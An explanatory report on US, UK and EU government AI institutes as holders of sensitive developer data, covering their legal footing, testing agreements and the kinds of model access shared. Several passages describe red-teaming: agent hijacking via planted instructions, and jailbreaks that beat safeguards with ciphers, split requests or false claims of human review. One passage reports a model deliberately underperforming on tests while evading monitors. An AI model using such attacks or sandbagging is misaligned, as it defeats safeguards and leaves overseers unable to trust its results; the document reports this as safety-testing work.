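# Government AI safety institutes as custodians of sensitive developer data

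## What are the government AI institutes, and why would a developer trust one with its secrets?

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models and advise officials on the models' capabilities and risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and the European Commission, the executive arm of the EU, founded an office with overlapping tasks two months later. The British and American institutes have no regulatory power over AI companies, so they depend on developers to give them access, which the leading developers have mostly done. Anthropic and OpenAI signed formal agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page on the institute's early history.

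Much of the institutes' work is pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its public release. Testers learn things that competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to know, such as where the model's safeguards fail. Developer data includes this knowledge, the test results and transcripts, and any internal documents the developer shares. The most valuable item a developer could hand over is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

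An institute and a developer can record their arrangement in a document such as a memorandum of understanding (MOU) or a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). An MOU states how the parties intend to work together, and courts usually will not enforce it. A CRADA is a contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner, with confidentiality rules set by federal statute. If something goes wrong, a company with only an MOU has to rely on general law for protection.

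### Three bodies and their legal footing

The American testing body, the US center for short, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, traces its creation to President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which assigned it to lead American AI safety efforts, including the evaluation of advanced models.

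That foundation lasted about fifteen months, until President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the old order, as reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. On June 3, 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the US center's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. The center stayed inside NIST, and evaluating models remained part of its job.

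The third name came out of an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, the executive branch replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. Within two weeks, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still had that name in November.

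In American government documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" (SI) means whatever US law already defines as AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. It does not mean a machine cleverer than people. Trump's order applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts old rules, contracts and grants, so a developer's contract with the center under an earlier name does not need redrafting because of the new term. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

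None of the three names came from Congress. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by its member Jay Obernolte to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, and the center still had no statute of its own at that point. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the bill would help insulate the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. The center's history supports the second claim, since one president created it by order and the next revoked the order and gave the center two new names. The first claim is weaker, because even with a statute the center would still sit in a department whose secretary the president can fire.

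The UK institute also dates from November 2023, when the government founded it as the AI Safety Institute after hosting an international summit on AI safety. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. It describes itself as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It has no founding statute either, so ministers could merge or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. In practice it has faced less disruption than the US center, keeping the same parent department through a change of government.

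The EU AI Office, like its counterparts in Washington and London, rests on an executive act, but the AI Act sets it apart from them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on February 21, 2024, places the office inside the Commission's directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology. The decision explains that the EU's institutions had reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission wanted to start preparing before the law's formal adoption. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models, according to *European Artificial Intelligence Office* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The founding decision lists investigating possible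 infringements among the office's tasks.

A developer deals with the US center or the UK institute by choice, and with the EU AI Office because it wants to sell in Europe. Sharing information with the US center or the UK institute may help it fix a model. The EU AI Office may also use the information it receives in a case against the developer.

### Money and staff

The US center has much less money than its British counterpart. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year in November 2026, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. EA Crux Project gives the same amount for the center's first budget in March 2024, so by these figures its funding has not grown, while the models it tests have changed greatly. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's operational budget at $15 million, though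 the two figures may count different things. Even the larger figure is about a fifth of what the UK institute spends.

The UK institute reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Longterm Wiki counted only about 30 researchers there in mid-2024. The institute's fund for outside research grants, at more than £15 million, is larger than the US center's entire yearly budget on either estimate. According to the 2025 to 2026 annual report from its parent department, DSIT, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

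Some members of Congress want to close the funding gap. When the House committee considered his bill, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million, which would have put it ahead of the UK institute. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what the center would need. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported it.

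The EU AI Office has no single comparable figure because its founding decision gave it no budget line of its own. Its officials come from staff the directorate already employed or redeployed, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, pays for its other staff and its operations.

An office with a small budget has fewer employees who could leak secrets. But secure computers are expensive, and so are engineers who could earn several times as much at the companies they examine. An office that cannot afford either will have trouble protecting the data it receives, and may also have trouble understanding it.

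### What a custodian owes

A custodian is a body that holds another party's confidential information under duties about who may see it and what it may be used for. Tax authorities and drug regulators have played this role for generations. For an AI institute the role comes down to four duties:

- Limit who sees the data. "The government" is a great many readers. The US center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has it coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, and a developer will want to know which of them can open the file.
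- Limit what the data is used for. A company that submits a model for a safety test has not agreed to supply evidence for a lawsuit or ammunition for a trade negotiation.
- Keep the data secure, against burglars from outside and careless or disloyal people inside.
- Answer for failures. Somebody has to notice a breach, tell the developer, and bear a cost for it.

The other duties depend on the last one. An office can promise confidentiality in good faith, but if no one faces consequences for a breach, the developer is relying on the character of the present staff. That is currently a weak safeguard at the US center, which lost two directors between April and November 2026 and had no permanent one when the Associated Press wrote about it.

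### The bargain

A developer that shares sensitive data with a government AI institute gets a skilled outside examination and a chance to make its case to officials before a crisis. But the data might leak to a rival or a foreign state, or the government might use it against the developer. A sensible developer shares only when it thinks both are unlikely.

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI addresses both fears. According to a summary by ANSI (2026), the private body that coordinates American technical standards, the order sets up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the federal government access to certain frontier models before broader release, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Under the order, the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so giving the government early access should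 not turn into asking its permission to release a model.

The public is also part of this bargain. Citizens pay for the institute and accept that they will not see most of what it sees. They benefit only if what the institute learns can affect a decision, such as whether a developer repairs a flaw, a minister acts, or users are warned. Even perfect secrecy would not justify the institute's funding if its work influenced nothing.

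By the summer of 2026, the US center faced this complaint. On June 26 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter to two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November the Associated Press story on ABC News stated as fact that the center had stopped publishing its research, and added that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the center might soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

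The center has not entirely stopped publishing. In November its page still listed its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and on November 24 the center released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Neither is a finding about an American company's unreleased model. GLM-5.2 has open weights, which anyone can download, so the center can publish an assessment of it without exposing secrets a developer entrusted to it.

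A finding can also matter without being published. The UK institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches and let it support their safety decisions. Private advice that leads a developer to delay a release may do more good than a report, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer followed such advice, ignored it, or never received any.

Voluntary access makes this harder. An institute that embarrasses a developer may lose access to that developer's next model, and both sides know it. The EU AI Office doesn't have this problem because its requests have legal force, but it should expect companies to let their lawyers decide how little to send, since it is also their regulator.

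AI self-acceleration puts the most strain on the bargain. It is the use of AI to speed up AI research and development, which can in turn produce better AI sooner. An institute can study part of this from outside by setting a model a research problem and scoring its answer, and the UK institute lists among its research questions how capable AI systems are at conducting their own AI research. But testing a model can't show whether a company is moving faster. That depends on how much of the research AI now does, how much time it saves, how the company divides its computing power, and which models it uses internally before outsiders know about them. This evidence, held inside the company, would reveal a research strategy that rivals would very much like to see, and it could also prompt a government to intervene. The developer therefore has both reasons to stay silent in the case where the public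 may most need to know.

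## What did the 2024 testing agreements promise, and what has replaced them?

A few short documents set out what developers have agreed to share with the US center and the UK institute. Outsiders can easily find the full text of only three, all British. The US center announced the first American agreements, separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, on August 29, 2024.

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum would give the center access to major new models before and after their public release. The center and the company would work together on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The center also planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

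The new MOUs went further than the voluntary safety commitments sixteen developers had already made, because they let the government review the models themselves, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Both companies sounded pleased. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, hoped the rest of the world would build on the arrangement, as quoted in Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" and thought it important that this happen at the national level, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

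Altman's remark about the national level was aimed at SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that OpenAI had opposed and that California's governor was about to decide on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* pointed out that companies would have faced penalties for breaking that law but face none for ignoring a voluntary MOU.

The announced terms leave developers considerable discretion over access. NIST described each MOU as a framework for access, which is weaker than an obligation to hand over a particular model by a particular date. It did not define a "major" model, so a company could plausibly treat an update as too small to count. It also tied access to public release, but a model that a company keeps for its own researchers has no release date to set the timing of the center's access. Such a model could matter a great deal for AI self-acceleration.

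### The missing terms

In its announcement, NIST did not say how long the MOUs last, how long the center may keep the material it receives, what it may use that material for, or what happens if someone breaks the terms. Neither the center nor the companies appear to have published the MOUs in full, and no copy is easy to find, though someone may have obtained one through a US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request.

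A developer's lawyers would probably look for the missing terms first. The public doesn't know whether the center must delete a tester's transcripts when the testing ends. A transcript that shows how to talk a model out of its safeguards stays dangerous for as long as people use that model or a similar one. The public also doesn't know which officials may see the results. The Commerce Department controls exports, and its export officials could be as interested as the researchers in a finding that a model is good at cyberattacks. If a transcript leaked, the company would want to know whether the MOU gave it a claim against the government or only a reason to stop cooperating.

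Access under the MOUs looks voluntary. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the center. A memorandum can still contain or refer to an enforceable secrecy clause, however. The MOUs probably combine voluntary access with some binding confidentiality terms, since few companies would lend out an unreleased product without them, but only their text could confirm this.

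### Britain starts with a handshake

The British arrangements began less formally, at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. A reader's comment under a 2024 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, quotes the speech. It also cites a press article in which Sunak said the companies had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave the Frontier AI Taskforce, the UK institute's forerunner.

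The official record contains much less. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, records that political leaders and ten companies or company divisions "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. It makes developers responsible for safety testing, but no company promises in it to give a model to a government. It also makes governments responsible for seeing to outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries". Read strictly, that wording gave Britain little claim to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which are American companies.

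By the spring of 2024 the informal agreement looked unreliable. Politico reported that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had shared models with the UK institute before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter added that Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then its strongest model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should answer only to American rules. Other people at the companies worried that intellectual property might leak, or that testing might delay a launch.

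The Center for AI Safety concluded from this that AI companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers replied that they could find no written commitment from the companies, and the newsletter's editors revised their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. The readers had the stronger argument, because the UK institute had nothing to hold the companies to without a written commitment. Still, the companies may well have gone against the spirit of what Sunak announced, and tellingly, none of them denied having made a promise when reporters asked.

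Written commitments followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a second summit in Seoul signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to be open with the public about how they manage severe risks, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. If they could not publish information, they "should still share" it in more detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

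That passage is the closest the summits came to a general rule for developer data, but it has two weaknesses for the UK. First, the document defines a company's home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, which for most of the leading signatories is the United States. The UK institute could still qualify as a "trusted actor", but the company decides who is one. Second, "as appropriate" lets the company decide what to send. The commitments are voluntary in any case.

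Access still improved. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and shared the results with the US center, according to FedScoop. Officials said the UK institute tested 16 models in its first year, one of them from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. The law had not changed in those months. The companies may have come to find the testing useful, or they may have disliked the publicity, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

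### Three memoranda from London

The British government then signed separate memoranda with three of the largest developers. All three are public in full. They cover much more than safety but contain few, if any, rules on handling secrets.

The first is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed on February 13, 2025. Most of it concerns online public services, science and the economy. One paragraph provides for Anthropic and the UK institute to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum also lists Anthropic's Economic Index, a collection of data on how people use its models, as a source of insight for the government. It has no confidentiality clause.

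OpenAI's memorandum followed in July. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a "new technical information sharing programme" with the UK institute and work to deepen knowledge "across government" of what models can do and what risks they carry. A developer might welcome better-informed ministers, but this work would mean more people learning about its models, and the memorandum sets no limit on how much they learn or what they do with it.

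The Google DeepMind memorandum of December 2025 is the most specific of the three. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give the UK institute priority technical access to its frontier models and to deepen "technical information exchange" on subjects including economic effects, emerging security risks and "indicators of accelerating AI progress". Neither of the other two memoranda mentions acceleration. This is only a start, because the parties did not define an indicator, set a schedule or say whether the company would report on its own laboratory or on the whole industry. But a government minister and the company's chief executive both signed the document, which makes acceleration data a subject of exchange with a government institute.

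Under the same memorandum, any data the parties share must comply with privacy law, including the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation, and they must sign a separate agreement before exchanging personal data. Privacy law protects information about people, so these terms do not cover the secrets a developer would most want to protect, such as a training method or a plan for dividing up computing power.

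The parties declared all three memoranda voluntary and not legally binding. Only Google DeepMind's has a fixed term, which is 36 months, so it should run until about the end of 2028. Each memorandum leaves any binding agreement between the same parties intact. A confidentiality contract may therefore exist alongside the public text, and it would be odd if none did, given what the institute tests.

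On the same day in December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a separate research MOU under which Google DeepMind would share "our proprietary models, data and ideas". The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the sharing as going both ways, with joint publications. Partners who exchange proprietary ideas and publish together need a rule about who can veto a paper, but neither announcement gives one.

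### The American rewrite

The US center had replaced its original MOUs with new versions by the spring of 2026. On May 5 the center, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. These build on earlier partnerships that the center had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

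Reporters disagreed about which deals the center had renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes the agreements with the three new companies as renegotiated. However, NIST's statement refers to previously announced partnerships, which were with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed that these two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST did not say when the agreements were rewritten and did not publish the new wording with the announcement.

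The two announcements, read side by side, still show a good deal of change. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety research and named one outside partner, the UK institute. In 2026 it wrote about national security:

- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the center convenes.
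- Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the model would do without them.
- The agreements are meant to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition".

The second and fourth items matter most to a company worried about its secrets. More agencies can now take part in the testing, and their findings can inform the government's view of competition with China as well as fixes to the model. These differences should be read with caution, because a press release may not reflect the exact terms of the agreements. The center may have done classified work under the old MOUs without publicizing it, and the omission of the UK may only reflect how the release was drafted. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for example, announced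 the company's American and British agreements together.

NIST also disclosed that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, so it was not waiting for launches, whatever the 2024 wording implied. According to Microsoft's post on the joint research, the company and NIST would develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft and the UK institute would study high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations.

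Six days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's page about the three agreements was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that visitors first got an error message and later landed on the center's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted that the deletion did not necessarily mean the testing had stopped, and Transformer's sources later said the center was continuing its tests. But when a press release is the only public evidence of an agreement's terms, an official can quickly remove that evidence.

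The public also knows little about the newer arrangements surrounding the agreements. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the halt in the center's public reports was supposed to last only while agencies carried out Trump's June executive order. On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order called for. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework replaces the company agreements or adds to them.

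At the end of September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, built around independent audits and strong internal controls. The headline of Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment's legal force as "morally binding". Meta and Nvidia signed, though neither was in the May testing announcement. Microsoft was in that announcement but is not among the signatories Duball lists. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. This could add outside scrutiny without adding to the data the government holds, unless the companies also agree to share the audits with the government.

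### What a developer would lose by leaving

There is no known penalty for leaving any of these agreements, though leaving has other disadvantages. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will neither help nor hurt the company when it competes for government work.

One benefit to developers is technical help. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described specific security improvements they made after testing by the US center and the UK institute. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that the institutes can also draw on national security information that the companies lack. Microsoft describes the relevant expertise as "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. The underlying point is sound, though a company announcing a partnership has reason to flatter its partner. A private laboratory can hire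 good hackers and biologists, but it can't read intelligence reports about what attackers are trying to do.

By this measure, a developer would probably lose more by leaving the UK institute than by leaving the US center. Transformer observed that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. That comparison may be unfair to the US center, since a flaw found in classified testing might never appear in a public document.

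Leaving the agreements would also hurt a developer politically. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May agreements were "political insurance." He warned corporate technology buyers that choosing an AI supplier without the Commerce Department's favor would be a serious risk, especially if they want federal contracts. On this view, a developer that left would worry its own customers.

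Anthropic's experience suggests that agreeing to testing gives a developer little protection from government action. The company had been a testing partner since 2024. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in June the Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The US center seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision, Transformer reported.

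Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, so it may be worth less to developers than it seems. But the government used powers that do not depend on any MOU, and it could use them just as easily against a company that had left its agreement. Staying at least gives a developer technical contacts inside the department that makes such decisions. That is probably reason enough for most developers to stay, though it gives them no particular reason to share more than they must.

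A company that left its agreement could refuse access to its next model, but officials would keep their knowledge of the previous one. Its ability to demand the return or deletion of its files would depend on the retention terms, and neither NIST's announcements nor the three British memoranda contain any.

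## What information do the institutes receive?

Developers mostly give the institutes access to a model, which usually means that testers send it requests while the model stays on the developer's computers. They also hand over some documents. A developer can't undo the theft of a document, although it can close a tester's stolen account within minutes.

The main kinds of developer data, from least to most harmful if leaked, are ordinary query access, versions of a model with reduced safeguards, the model's visible reasoning, details of its safeguards, fine-tuning access, internal safety documents, and the model's weights. The ranking is rough, since leaking a routine internal memo would do less damage than leaking a good description of how a safeguard fails.

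### Query access and the joint tests of 2024

With query access, a tester sends text to the model and reads its reply, much as a customer does, but before release. Someone who stole the tester's login could use the model and learn roughly how capable it is until the developer closed the account.

Two joint American and British evaluations in late 2024 show how much testers can learn this way. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two bodies then called themselves, reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October. Many of the tests ran the model as an agent that could use software tools over many steps. Testers can do this without the model's weights. Their software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a proposed action, which the software ran on an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the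 result to the next prompt and repeated the cycle until the model finished or ran out of time.

Each institute ran its own tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. In biology, the US center used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

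The other joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers OpenAI's o1, released that December, and leaves out safeguards. The US center tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 45 percent of them at least once, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. It compared less well on the UK institute's 47 challenges, solving 79 percent at the easier "technical non-expert" level, against 90 percent for the best comparison model, and tying at 46 percent at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level. Someone who read only the American results would have thought o1 was clearly ahead, which is a fair argument for having more than one tester.

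Both tests took place during "a limited period of access" before release, and the reports' descriptions of their methods don't give its dates. The testers also had to work around problems with an early version of o1, which had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They shared initial findings with each developer before launch. Both reports warn that the results don't show whether a model is safe to release, and that users with more time will probably find techniques the testers missed.

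*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on a forum for effective altruists, raised the same worry about the UK institute's test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. It argued that a tester with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability that users later find. It inferred that the institute's access was shallow because Anthropic had not said otherwise, which suggests shallow access but does not prove it.

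Skilled testers can still find serious problems without deep access. In July 2025 the US center examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. They found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

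The testers first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

Query access suited that job because a real attacker would have faced the same product. It is much less useful for finding information that a model contains but does not output.

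### Models with fewer safeguards

If a model refuses to answer a question about growing a dangerous virus, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered correctly. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, in which the developer has removed some or all of the guardrails. A thief who gained access to this version could ask it anything until the developer noticed, and could keep the answers.

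There is strong evidence that developers share models with reduced or no safeguards. The version of o1 in the 2024 test lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK institute helpful-only models. That year both institutes also received Anthropic models ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added each layer of defense. By May 2026 the US center was describing such access as frequent.

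Anthropic's product line shows how much this difference can matter to a company. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to their *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted can access it directly.

### Visible reasoning and safeguard designs

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before answering, producing text called a chain of thought. Testers read it for signs that a model has recognized a test or is deliberately underperforming. A rival could use leaked reasoning to train its own model, so developers have a commercial reason to hide it. When the UK institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

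OpenAI let the UK institute read the chain of thought of its monitors, the internal models that watch for misuse. This helped testers find weaknesses in the monitors more efficiently.

Reading a model's reasoning has become a less reliable way to check on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but an institute that sees only a model's text now has more reason to ask for other kinds of access.

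Details of safeguards are more sensitive than reasoning because they could help someone attack the public version of a model until the developer redesigned the defense. Both companies shared such details in 2025, and the resulting work is the best-documented case of deep access.

The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have kept locking the testers out. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked again after OpenAI strengthened its defenses.

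The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, attacks that defeat a safeguard across many harmful requests. Others described settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed its product settings, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content. By the end, the institute thought the full system was substantially stronger. It was still possible to find a universal jailbreak, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

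Anthropic's work with the two institutes focused on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued testing afterward. Anthropic explained the system's architecture and let testers see the classifiers' scores during testing. These scores, which ordinary users don't see, show a tester when a failed attempt came close to getting through, so the tester can try a small change.

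The testers found that they could get past the early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this. They also got harmful requests through by writing them in cipher or splitting them into innocent-looking fragments. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so basic that Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard instead of just blocking that attack. The teams communicated daily during critical phases.

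Real attackers don't have such help, which is one objection to these tests. OpenAI concedes this and says some of the failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. But the developer's help makes up for a shortage of time, since a government team may have weeks to test a popular model that criminals can attack for years. An attacker might also get the same details from a disloyal employee.

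Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which naturally prefer to describe flaws they have fixed. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and safeguard details. It does not list flaws that the companies have not fixed.

### Fine-tuning, internal documents and weights

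Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. A tester could use it to see whether a little extra training removes the safeguards or reveals an ability the model doesn't show when asked. A thief with the same access could build a custom version for crime, although the developer could still shut it down if it ran on the company's machines. Neither company listed fine-tuning among the things it shared in its 2025 account, and there is no well-documented public case involving a closed model.

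Companies have shared internal safety documents. Anthropic gave the institutes records of known vulnerabilities, reports on its safeguards, and detailed content rules that included specific prohibited requests. OpenAI gave the UK institute its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. A list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker, and a developer can't disable a document the way it can disable an account. The documents the two companies describe concern misuse, and neither company mentions sharing acceleration data.

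Weights would be the worst thing to lose, because a thief could run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and pass copies to others. No developer or institute has publicly reported a transfer of secret weights to either government. The US center has tested models whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.2. OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra's weights and restricts who can reach them even inside the company, so it probably wouldn't send a copy to a government office without strict precautions.

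Classified testing could change this, because a computer cut off from the internet can't send questions to a model on a company's ordinary servers. The model would have to run inside the protected network, which might put a copy of the weights on government premises or on secure machines that the developer or a cloud company manages. NIST has said only that the agreements support testing in classified environments, which leaves both possibilities open.

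### Results and transcripts

Testing also creates sensitive information that neither the institute nor the developer had at the start. A transcript shows how to repeat a jailbreak, and it may also contain answers from a helpful-only model that are dangerous by themselves. The UK institute did not say why it withheld its 2024 biology findings, but this danger is a likely reason.

The two ChatGPT Agent flaws lost much of their value to attackers once OpenAI fixed them, but other findings stay useful for longer. The government testers also built an automated system that strengthens a weak jailbreak through repeated small improvements. Anthropic was still using the resulting attack to improve its defenses when it described the system in September 2025. A thief who stole the system could keep producing new attacks, perhaps against other companies' models too.

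People outside the institute can also see transcripts. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read them alongside the US center's own experts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might be able to do in a real attack. So other agencies were seeing material from these tests in 2024, before the US center's 2026 announcement mentioned evaluators from across government.

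Test scores alone can also be sensitive. A rival who saw them before a launch would learn how strong the next product will be. An institute that tests several companies' unreleased models can also compare those models, which none of the companies could do.

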